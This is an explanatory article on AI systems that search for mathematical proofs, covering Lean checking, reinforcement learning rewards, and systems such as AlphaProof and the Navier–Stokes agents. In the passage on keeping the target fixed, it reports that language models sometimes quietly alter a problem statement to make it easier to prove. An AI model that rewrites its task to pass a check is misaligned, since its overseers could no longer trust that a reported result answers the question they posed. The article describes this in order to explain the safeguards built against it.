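# AI systems in search of mathematics: formal proofs as objectives or as guide rails, and who sets the targets

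## Conjectures, formal proofs and how AI systems search for them

AI systems now prove mathematical statements that people had tried to prove for decades, and another kind of program can check many of these proofs step by step.

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved. A computer can test, for example, the claim that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, which may repeat (7 = 2 + 2 + 3 and 21 = 3 + 7 + 11). A single exception would refute the claim, but only a proof can establish it, because infinitely many odd numbers remain however many the computer checks. A proof is a chain of steps that starts from axioms (the few statements that mathematicians accept without argument) or from results already proved, and each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. Once a conjecture is proved, it is called a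 theorem.

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose mixed with symbols. They leave out steps that an expert can supply and rely on other experts to check the proof. Long proofs are hard to check this way. Harald Helfgott, of France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof of the three-primes claim in 2013. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed it only in November 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

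### How a computer checks a proof

For a computer to check a proof, somebody must first write the claim in a language with no room for interpretation. The result is a formal statement. The argument then has to go into the same language, in steps so small that a program can verify each one mechanically. A program that does this, and accepts or rejects the proof, is a proof checker. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language and proof checker in one, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

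```
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers a and b (the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on), and states after the second colon that the order of addition makes no difference. The proof comes after the sign `:=` and takes up the whole second line, which applies `Nat.add_comm`, a fact from Lean's library, to a and b. Lean works out which equation this proves and accepts the theorem because it matches the equation in the first line. If the second line were `Nat.add_comm b a`, it would prove b + a = a + b. Any reader would accept that, but Lean would reject it because it is not the equation in the first line.

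A formal statement can also be written without a proof. The textbook *Mathematics in Lean* states Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, in two lines of code. It puts the word `sorry` in place of the proof, a placeholder that Lean accepts provisionally and flags. Lean does not guarantee that a formal statement means what its author intended.

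Few people write long proofs in the bare style of the example. They use tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" that run small programs to fill in the detail. Those programs may contain mistakes, so Lean passes the finished, fully detailed proof to the kernel, a small core that, in the words of Lean's reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". A faulty tactic can therefore waste time, but it cannot get a bad proof accepted. Users still have to trust the kernel, which has failed before. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, mentions a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false statement through. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, as a safeguard, users can export a proof and run it through a checker that other people wrote in another programming language, on another machine if they like.

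Most formal proofs start from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain, and hardly any start from the axioms. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate study. *Introduction to Lean*, a university lecture from 2026, counts about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. The definitions matter as much as the theorems because the meaning of a formal statement about primes, for example, depends on the library's definition of "prime".

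Until recently, experts did nearly all of this translation slowly, by hand. Autoformalisation uses an AI system to do it, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. Taylor calls the process autoformalisation when the model writes the Lean code with little human input, and semi-autoformalisation when a person guides the definitions and statements. Taylor reports that in February 2026 formalising a research paper this way was far from trivial and the code was extremely poor, but that both the process and the code had improved dramatically nine months later. Some expertise is still necessary, though perhaps less than one would expect. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor could check with confidence that the models had formalised Taylor's own papers correctly.

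### Choosing, searching and checking

Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* describes two ways a computer can help establish a claim, by helping to find a proof or helping to verify one. Somebody must also choose the claim. A mathematical search therefore involves choosing a target (the statement or problem to settle), searching for a proof, and checking the results, and different people or machines can do each job. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose a question from 1983 about whether a certain optimisation method always converges. ChatGPT proposed arguments, most of which contained errors. Ryu read them, kept the correct parts and fed them back. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine for its article *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He had a proof of a simplified version after about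 twelve hours and the full result after a few more days.

Choosing what to prove is hard because there are far too many true statements. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately trivial example. Joining k proved statements in pairs with "and" yields roughly k² new true statements, and repeating the step yields k⁴, then k⁸. Ten statements become about a hundred million in three rounds, none of them worth reading. An AI system therefore needs a criterion besides correctness to select its targets. In the paper's general scheme for such systems, the target may come from outside, or the system may generate it from what it has already proved, for instance by noticing that a property holds in every example so far and guessing that it always holds.

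Search uses most of the computing. If there are b possible next steps at each point in a proof, and the shortest proof is D steps long, trying every sequence of steps takes time proportional to b^D. With ten choices at each step and a proof of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. Working forward from known results and backward from the target at the same time, until the two searches meet, cuts the number of sequences to about 2b^(D/2). The same machine would then finish in twenty seconds, provided it could store everything it had found.

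Real proofs are much longer than twenty steps, so the trick alone is not enough. Practical systems also reduce b by considering only a few promising facts at each step and dropping approaches that look hopeless. A trained model can help by ranking the options. The growth is still exponential, and Barkeshli and colleagues think the main way around it is to shorten proofs with good new definitions or intermediate results, each of which replaces a long stretch of argument with a single step.

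Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one, because the checker only follows steps that have already been found. A long proof can still require a powerful computer. According to the Xena post, compiling the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, produced for Fermat's Last Theorem required borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But the check does not depend on where the proof came from. *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), identifies this feature, a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, as the reason Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics. Language models make confident mistakes, but the kernel rejects faulty proofs, so a mistake wastes an attempt and does not enter the record as a theorem.

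### Reward, and why mathematics suits it

Many of these systems learn through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each moment the system is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and yields a numerical reward. In proof search, the state might be what remains to be shown, and the action the next step of the argument. The system's policy gives the probability of each possible action in a given state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Actions that tended to lead to reward become more probable and others less probable, so the system does not need to be shown how to find a proof.

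In most fields, it is hard to get a reliable reward for training an AI system. Scoring an essay or legal advice takes a human judge, or a second model that imitates one, and both are expensive or unreliable. In mathematics, a developer can give a reward of 1 when the proof checker accepts a proof and 0 when it does not, and can repeat this millions of times without asking a mathematician. Barkeshli and colleagues compare the search for a proof to playing a game, where a win is equally unambiguous. A system has nothing to learn from if it always wins or never wins, so the training problems must be solvable but not too easy.

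A reward of this kind requires a statement to prove. Barkeshli and colleagues call a reward extrinsic when someone outside the system specifies it in advance, for example by supplying a theorem to prove. But much of mathematics consists of finding the statement as well as the proof, and a system that does this needs an intrinsic reward. Rewarding the system for every new state it reaches works for learning a maze but fails in mathematics, because nearly all new states there are uninteresting.

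### The position in December 2026

In spring 2026, Quanta Magazine could still report that no single AI result in mathematics was a world-beating breakthrough. AI systems have since settled some of the most famous open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the primes are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified both the statement and the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Lean's kernel and a second, separately written kernel had found no errors. The largest single release by a laboratory, OpenAI's in October, contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with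 some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean*. Formalising older mathematics has also become faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to formalise the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours.

Lean's kernel accepts both the Riemann hypothesis and `swap_sum`, but its check does not measure what either is worth. For the Riemann hypothesis this hardly mattered, because mathematicians had agreed on the target for generations and only the proof was missing. In another search, the valuable result was not the target. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites computer programs to raise a score, to look for cases that maximise a measure of complexity connected with the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. When they studied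 the program it produced, they found cubes of very high dimension in a structure that specialists had examined for fifty years, and they recognised the value of the find. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," one of them, Jordan Ellenberg, told Quanta Magazine.

An accepted proof is a workable goal for a single theorem, but Barkeshli and colleagues write that nobody knows what a system should maximise for mathematics as a whole. This raises the question of whether proof sets the direction of the search or only checks the results while something else determines the direction, and who decides what that direction is.

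## A formal proof as the objective and as a constraint

A proof checker takes a formal statement S and a candidate proof p, and returns C(S, p) = 1 if it accepts p as a proof of S and 0 if it rejects p. The checker's effect on a search depends on what the AI system is free to choose.

When a formal proof is the objective, someone fixes a target statement T before the search begins. The system chooses only the proof p, and it tries to maximize the probability that C(T, p) = 1. An accepted proof of any other statement does not count.

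When proof is a guide rail, the system chooses both the statement S and the proof p. A value function V(S) scores how much a proof of S would be worth. The system looks for the highest-scoring statement it can find with a proof that the checker accepts, so that C(S, p) = 1.

Keeping T fixed takes some care. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system that writes proofs for problems people supply, and reports that language models sometimes alter a problem to make it easier. The system therefore checks the problem statement word by word against the original. Without such a check, a system meant to prove T can in effect choose its own S and maximise ease of proof.

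### One search, two results

In this example, a system considers five statements about n² + n + 41, where n is a natural number, and looks for a proof of each. The values in the last column are arbitrary.

| Statement | Does the checker accept a proof? | V |
|---|---|---|
| n² + n is even for every n | yes | 3 |
| n² + n + 41 is odd for every n | yes | 1 |
| n² + n + 41 is prime for every n | no | 10 |
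| n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 | yes | 6 |
| 0² + 0 + 41 = 41 | yes | 0 |

Suppose the target is the claim that n² + n + 41 is odd for every integer n. The system first proves that n² + n is even by writing it as n(n + 1), the product of two consecutive integers, one of which must be even. Adding 41 makes the result odd, and the system returns the target with its proof.

If the checker is only a guide rail, the same search returns the run of forty primes, which has the highest value of the four proved statements. The claim that the formula always gives a prime would have a higher value, but it can't be proved because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Without the checker, the system would have returned that false claim.

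If we change the last column to 1 for the target and 0 for everything else, the guide-rail search also returns the target. The same holds in general. Because a search can fail, we compare systems by the expected value of V(S) × C(S, p), which is zero when the proof is rejected. When V is 1 on T and 0 elsewhere, the product is 1 exactly when the system returns an accepted proof of T, so its expected value is the probability of proving T. A system with proof as objective maximises this same probability, so proof as objective is a special case of proof as guide rail.

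### Whether all exploration is optimisation

If one formula covers both uses, perhaps exploration just optimises a different function. Novelty search is a good test, because its inventors presented it as an alternative to pursuing objectives. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, rewarded candidate solutions for behaving unlike earlier ones, whether or not they came closer to the goal. But *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes novelty search as a standard evolutionary algorithm with a measure of novelty in place of the usual score. Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, also finds it hard to turn open-ended search into an algorithm distinct from optimisation.

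A more radical version of the objection covers everything that any system does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, whose behaviour still maximises some utility function. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs such a function by giving a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what a chosen pattern of behaviour prescribes, and −1 otherwise. The mathematical equivalent is to wait until a search returns some statement, then set V to 1 on that statement and 0 elsewhere. The search has now maximised V. But a value function explains the direction of a search only if someone can state it without looking at the result, and nobody could have written V down beforehand. V also does not help to predict what the next search will return.

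Nor does every set of preferences fit a value function. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a goal can take the form of a reward to maximise. They start from preferences between possible histories of an agent and its surroundings, and they need four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
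- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: for an option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

These conditions are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition, which governs how much a preference between two futures shrinks when the same step comes before both.

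Completeness is hard to satisfy in mathematics. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a reward excludes values that cannot be compared or put on a common scale. A mathematician may be unable to say whether a new theorem about knots is worth more than, less than, or exactly as much as a new theorem about primes. Any V still ranks them, and that ranking comes from whoever wrote V.

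The objection is still right about most systems that people build. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, accept that all machine learning needs an objective, and ask how far optimisation can produce the outcomes people value. Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning researchers use it both for maximising total reward and for a particular accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon. Any search with a value function has a goal in the first sense, but the accomplishment is specified in advance only when a formal proof is the objective.

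### When V is fixed, who fixes it and what the system keeps

In novelty search, V changes as the search proceeds. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) scores a new behaviour by its average distance from its nearest neighbours among everything found so far. A result therefore loses its value once the system has found it. In the example above, a second search with the same V would return the forty primes again, while a novelty score would push the search towards something else.

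In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search did significantly better than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal, both at getting through mazes and at making a two-legged robot walk. Their explanation is that a measure of progress can mislead. In a maze, for example, a dead end close to the exit scores well. The mathematician Reuben Hersh reviewed Lehman and Stanley's later book on the subject in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* (2015), and concluded that in general, rewarding novelty is a better way to reach a difficult goal than heading straight for it. But mazes and walking robots are very different from mathematics, where a reward for novelty alone fails.

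Who sets V is a separate question. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's own goals from the goals a designer has for it. In current mathematical systems, the goals mostly come from people. *MECA* (2026) observes that recent work has largely dealt with targets from people, benchmarks or existing texts, and that systems which search more freely usually do so within a predefined class of objects and under a fixed score. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, likewise notes that the problem statement given to AlphaEvolve already determines whether it is looking for a set, a sequence or some other familiar kind of object. People therefore restrict which S the system can choose and also decide how to score it. Even a system that proposes its own problems may have a V that its developers chose.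 The system in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026), for example, has "problem taste" as its explicit target.

The roles also differ in what happens to side results. A system that only has to prove that n² + n + 41 is odd can discard the fact that n² + n is even as soon as it has used it. The system in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) starts with the rules of a formal system and no problem set, builds a library of theorems from its own proof searches, and learns to use them in later proofs. Keeping side results also lets people apply a different V afterwards. Mathematicians did this when they found hypercubes in AlphaEvolve's output, which they would have missed if they had kept only the score.

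### The discovery loop

Searching for a single proof is only part of what a mathematical AI system may do. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a loop that starts with goal generation, in which the system receives a theorem to prove or a problem to solve, or generates one from what it already knows. It then makes an attempt within a time limit, storing the proof if it succeeds and any partial results if it doesn't. In the learning step, the system may get better at finding proofs and making conjectures, and it may turn a component that recurs in proofs into a new definition. Before the loop repeats, the system curates its library by deciding what to add and what to remove, because a larger library also gives it more options to search through.

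When a formal proof is the objective, the target T comes from outside the system at the goal-generation stage. The proof checker determines whether the attempt succeeded, and its result can serve as the reward for learning. Choosing which results to store matters only to the extent that they help prove T or later targets.

When proof is a guide rail, the checker still checks each proof attempt, but V mainly affects the two ends of the loop. During goal generation, it influences which statements the system tries, before anyone knows whether they have proofs. During curation, it determines which proved statements the system keeps. The two judgements can differ, because a promising conjecture may turn out to follow in two lines from a known theorem. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a result may not be worth remembering if it is easy to re-derive from more significant ones.

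They offer no objective function for the whole loop, and they say that how to reward new definitions and exploration is an open research problem. As of April 2026, they knew of no system that had passed what they call the acid test, which is to keep making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs.

One of their suggestions falls between the two roles. Developers could choose a broad class of problems, such as equations that require whole-number solutions, and draw examples at random. The system would earn a reward each time it showed how to find the solutions or proved that finding them is intrinsically hard. Here people fix V in advance but do not pick a particular T. The reward would encourage the system to develop general theorems that nobody requested, since these could help it with equations it has not yet seen.

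### Observation-driven and goal-driven conjectures

Where a system's statements come from also affects what it finds. Gangloff calls a conjecture observation-driven if someone noticed a pattern in many cases and generalised it, and goal-driven if someone adopted it because, if true, it would yield another result they wanted.

The Collatz conjecture is observation-driven. It says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 5, this gives 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Gangloff sees no motive for the conjecture beyond the pattern in the computed cases. ACM Ubiquity, a computing magazine, points out that a machine-learning system would probably infer from millions of examples that the conjecture is true, but that would not be a proof. A pattern can hold for many cases and then fail, as with n² + n + 41, which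 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents collaborate on mathematics, lists the full Collatz conjecture as open and presents a manuscript from September 2026 on a weaker result, that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps.

The Frey curve is the goal-driven case. Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem were false, so that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c and some prime p of at least 5. Gerhard Frey considered the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), built from this solution, and proposed in 1986 that it would lack a property called modularity. Ken Ribet published a proof of this in 1990. In 1995 Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, published a proof that every curve in a large class is modular, and Frey's curve would belong to that class. It would then have to be both modular and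 not modular, so neither the curve nor the solution can exist.

Gangloff treats the whole effort to prove modularity for this curve as goal-driven, since its purpose was to prove Fermat's theorem. But the general modularity conjecture dates from the 1950s, and mathematicians had other reasons to believe it. Frey connected it with Fermat's theorem, which gave Wiles a reason to work on it.

The value of a goal-driven conjecture is how much a proof of it would raise the chance of proving T. An observation-driven conjecture needs some other source of value, but once mathematicians take it up, it can become a fixed target for everyone else, as the Collatz conjecture has. Some conjectures belong to neither kind. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a mechanical rule that turns "if A, then B" into "if B, then A". Given that every multiple of 4 is even, it conjectures that every even number is a multiple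 of 4, which fails at 2. Nobody observed a pattern or wanted the result, so the system depends on a proof or a counterexample to sort good conjectures from bad.

Gangloff also distinguishes an easier and a harder form of goal-driven work. In the easier form, a system works backward from T to an intermediate lemma, using known lemmas and constructions. In the harder form, someone has to invent the connecting object, as Frey did. In August 2026 Gangloff expected current systems to manage only the easier form, but acknowledged that this bet could prove wrong. It rests on a pattern in the results published by then, which is weak evidence for a lasting limit.

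### Cases that test the definitions

A system may be allowed to disprove T as well as prove it. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, allows this so that false conjectures are still solvable tasks. V is then 1 on both T and its negation. Proof is still the objective, because the system can give either answer but can't choose the question. If the question is whether n² + n + 41 is always prime, the system can succeed by proving that n = 40 is a counterexample. A disproof can be a major result. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, and for those no answer is rewarded.

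Proof remains the objective when a system invents its own lemmas, as long as the reward depends only on proving T. Such a system has more to explore, because in research, as *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes it, only the final theorem is fixed and each intermediate statement has to be chosen. But a lemma still matters only because it helps to prove T. The same applies to new definitions, provided they leave the meaning of T unchanged. The role of proof changes when the system also keeps a lemma or definition for a reason other than its use in proving T.

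The system that Aggarwal and colleagues built is harder to classify. It proposes its own statements about geometric shapes and earns its largest reward for provable ones, so provability is both the filter and most of V. That alone would favour trivial statements, so the designers added checks against degenerate ones, a small reward for length, and a second agent that controls which examples the first receives. The system fits the guide-rail definition because it chooses S, but much of its direction comes from these additions. It also used Betti numbers, which describe features such as the holes in a shape, significantly more often when its conjectures had to be provable. A filter that does not rank the statements it accepts can therefore still change where a system searches, if the system learns from the statements that pass.

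An instruction to "find something interesting" does not specify V. Hertzmann calls tasks like this underspecified problems, in which finding the specific goal is part of the search. For example, a band may go into the studio to record a good song without knowing what kind of song it will be. Hertzmann also quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who said he had never started with a particular goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics".

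Such an instruction still excludes a lot. The Washington Post quotes an example from geology: the average colour of a rock on Earth is a possible subject of research, but probably not an interesting one. People can agree on such cases without being able to write down a general rule, so the system has to get its V from somewhere else, such as its training. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes building an AI mathematician that optimises for how interesting a conjecture is, rather than how provable it is, as an open problem. It also reports that machine and human judgements of interest diverge. A system could therefore follow the instruction, return only proofs that the checker accepts, and still maximise a V that the person who gave the instruction would reject.

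## Systems given a fixed statement to prove

A fixed statement determines what counts as success, but the system still has to find a proof. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced AlphaProof as a reinforcement learning system for formal mathematics. It is a useful early example because its developers later described the method in Nature. Newer systems have overtaken it but face the same difficulty, which is that they learn from successful attempts and have none when they start on a hard problem.

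### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

A system that learns by trial and error needs many problems to practise on. AlphaProof's developers used autoformalisation to produce 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Mistranslations do less harm in training than in research. If an exercise changes meaning when translated into Lean, a proof of the new version is still correct, and the system can learn from it.

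*AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on an article by AlphaProof developer Julian Schrittwieser, describes proving as a game in which each move is a tactic. The position is the list of remaining goals. The system picks a tactic, and Lean runs it and returns either an error message or a new list of goals. The system wins when the list is empty.

AlphaProof chooses each proof step by searching a tree of unfinished proofs. It tries several steps from each unfinished proof, estimates how promising the results are, and spends most of its remaining time on the branches that look best. The search is similar to that of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

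In mathematics, a single step can also split one goal into several, all of which the system must prove. For example, induction splits the claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) into two goals. The first is to prove the claim for n = 0, which is trivial. The second is to prove that if the claim holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1, which takes a little algebra: n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². AlphaProof values such a split by its hardest goal, because proving the easy one doesn't help if the system can't prove the other.

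AlphaProof's developers tested it on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, according to Particle News. A separate geometry system brought the total to four out of six, which Nature Asia describes as equivalent to a silver medal. The developers acknowledged that AlphaProof has limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

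### Getting a first success

Suppose a system makes an attempt p at a proof, and the reward R is 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. In the simplest training rule, the network's adjustable numbers then change by

α × R × ∇ log π(p)

Here π(p) is the probability that the network produces p, the gradient ∇ gives the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. After a failure, R is 0 and the network does not change, even if the attempt was nearly correct.

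If a proof takes twelve steps and the system has a one-in-ten chance of choosing each step correctly, an attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻¹². After a million attempts, the chance of having found a proof is about one in a million, and the system does not improve until it finds one.

Training on easier variants of a problem can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to solve it. In an invented example, the system solves a variant that needs only four of the twelve steps after about 10,000 attempts, and training then raises its chance of getting each of those steps right from one in ten to one in two. A second variant, which needs the same four steps and four new ones, takes about 160,000 attempts. After similar training on the new steps, the full problem takes about 2.6 million. The total is under three million attempts, compared with a trillion without the variants.

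A lemma that splits the twelve-step proof into two six-step halves can save as much, since each half takes about a million attempts. But the system has to know which lemma to prove, because there are far too many provable statements for it to reach the target by proving whatever it can.

For difficult targets, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which training continues while the system works on the problem. It generates many easier variants of the target, tries to prove them, learns from the proofs it finds, and uses what it has learned on the target.

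Not every variant is useful. For the claim about odd numbers, one variant might be the single case n = 10, which the system can prove by adding ten numbers, without learning anything about induction. Another might be that the first n even numbers add up to n(n + 1). This needs almost the same proof as the target, so practice on it carries over. A good set of variants therefore has to contain problems that are easy enough to solve and similar enough to the target to help with it. The system explores statements that nobody asked it to prove, but only as practice for the target.

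### Intermediate goals that are too strong or too weak

A lemma helps to prove a conclusion from given assumptions only if the lemma follows from the assumptions and the conclusion follows from the lemma. A proposed lemma can fail either condition. Suppose the target is that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. The lemma "n³ − n is always a multiple of 12" would be enough, but it is too strong to be true, since 2³ − 2 = 6. The lemma "n³ − n is always even" is true but too weak, because an even number need not be a multiple of 6. The lemma "n³ − n is the product of the three consecutive integers n − 1, n and n + 1" works, because at least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3.

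*Thinking Like a Mathematician* describes a system of language model agents designed to address these two failures. Forward workers develop proofs from established results. A backward scout starts from the conclusion and looks for conditions that would be enough to prove it. An adversarial scout looks for counterexamples to proposed lemmas. These agents work at the same time in separate sessions so that none inherits another's assumptions. A verifier checks results before they enter a shared record. A coordinator reads the agents' reports and decides what to try to prove next.

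The system's developers tested it on three open problems, including one that Joseph Yukich posed in 1989. Yukich's problem starts with n random points on a square, each holding an equal share of a heap of sand. The sand must be spread evenly over the square while moving the shortest possible distance on average. Yukich knew that this average distance is of the order of √(log n / n), and asked whether the ratio of the two approaches a constant as n grows. Mathematicians already knew the constant for a square whose opposite edges are joined, so the agents tried to extend the result to the ordinary square. They took functions that measure the distance on the ordinary square and tried to correct them near the boundary so that their values on opposite edges matched, using the same correction for all functions with the same boundary values.

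This goal was too strong. The adversarial scout found functions that were already as steep as the problem allows, and any such correction made them steeper. The backward scout showed that the theorem required preserving only the average of the best scores across the whole family, not each function, so the coordinator changed the task. The new argument takes two similar functions and halves their difference, which cancels the features they share and leaves the average best score unchanged. For example, if the scores in a group run from −3 to 7, the best half-difference scores (7 − (−3))/2 = 5. The best original score is 7, or 3 if the random variation is reversed, which is equally likely, so its average is also 5. The agents completed the proof, and Lean verified it.

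The second problem was a 2014 conjecture by Jean-François Le Gall. It says that the distance between every pair of junctions in a large random network of triangles can be read off from a drawing of the network on a sphere, in which a disk surrounds each junction and neighbouring disks touch. The obvious goal was to control randomly chosen junctions. The backward scout tested whether this would be enough and constructed drawings in which a whole arc shrinks to a point. A random sample would almost certainly miss the arc because it has no area. The agents therefore had to rule out even a single exceptional pair of junctions, a task the scout formulated in the thirty-sixth round.

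The third problem needed a weaker goal than the one first tried. Harold Grad conjectured in 1970 that the volumes a plasma can occupy in equilibrium inside a fixed ring-shaped vessel form a set of positive length on the number line. Danus, an existing system of agents, looked for a continuous family of equilibria, whose volumes would fill an interval. But a set with gaps can also have positive length, so the scout's version of the task let the agents skip the settings where the argument failed. The agents proved the claim for vessels close enough to rotationally symmetric ones.

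Danus proved only conditional theorems on the Le Gall and Grad problems. This suggests that the scouts may have helped, but the two systems ran under different conditions, so the comparison does not show how much the scouts contributed. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* proposes a better test, in which different versions of the system would start from the same stalled proof with the same model and computing budget.

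The developers also ran the agents on nine Erdős problems that others had already solved. One concerns n arrows of length 1 in a plane, followed one after another, with a coin toss deciding whether each is followed forwards or backwards. An earlier proof had shown that the chance of finishing within √2 of the start is at least c/n for some positive constant c. The agents found a different proof, verified in Lean, that gives an explicit lower bound of 1/(15552n).

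The developers worried most about a mistake they call reasoning-chain overfitting. An agent that gets stuck often adds a condition that would make the difficult step work, then spends the next round trying to prove that condition, and so on. A proof checker would not have caught this, because every result along the way may be correct while the work drifts away from the target. Fixing the target does not prevent it either, because comparing the work with the target only shows whether the whole proof is finished.

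### Navier–Stokes: a fixed question with both answers open

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where speeds grow without bound in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

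OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, in September, the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems after hearing rumours that others had solved two of them. It ran the model as large groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others received C and D, so together they covered both possible answers.

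OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. One was about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a flow can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and added the Euler solution to the agents' prompts. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect and share each group's most useful ideas. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.

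The Euler problem served much the same purpose as AlphaProof's variants, but people chose it. AlphaProof trains on the variants it solves, which changes its network, while the Navier–Stokes agents read the Euler solution as part of their instructions.

The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents running at once, and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches thin, shrinking as it speeds up. The fluid starts at rest under a smooth outside force, and its energy stays finite while its speed grows without limit. The hard part was making very large terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. The solution proves version C, and also D.

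The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) across all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price.

Lean had a much smaller part in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes search than in AlphaProof's, where it responds to every tactic. OpenAI describes the formal proof as an additional stage, in which GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify the agents' result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argues that the published material narrows the original claim.

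Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but also as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions fit. The four versions of the question were fixed from the start, and the agents found the vortex and proved that it works. People decided which easier problems to include, where to concentrate the computing, and when to pass ideas between groups. But the mathematical ideas in those later prompts came from the agents' results.

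### Fermat's Last Theorem: a known statement and a known proof

For Fermat's Last Theorem, people had settled much more in advance. The agents had the statement and a proof to follow, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. Anthropic contrasts this work, in which only the formal proof was new, with the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

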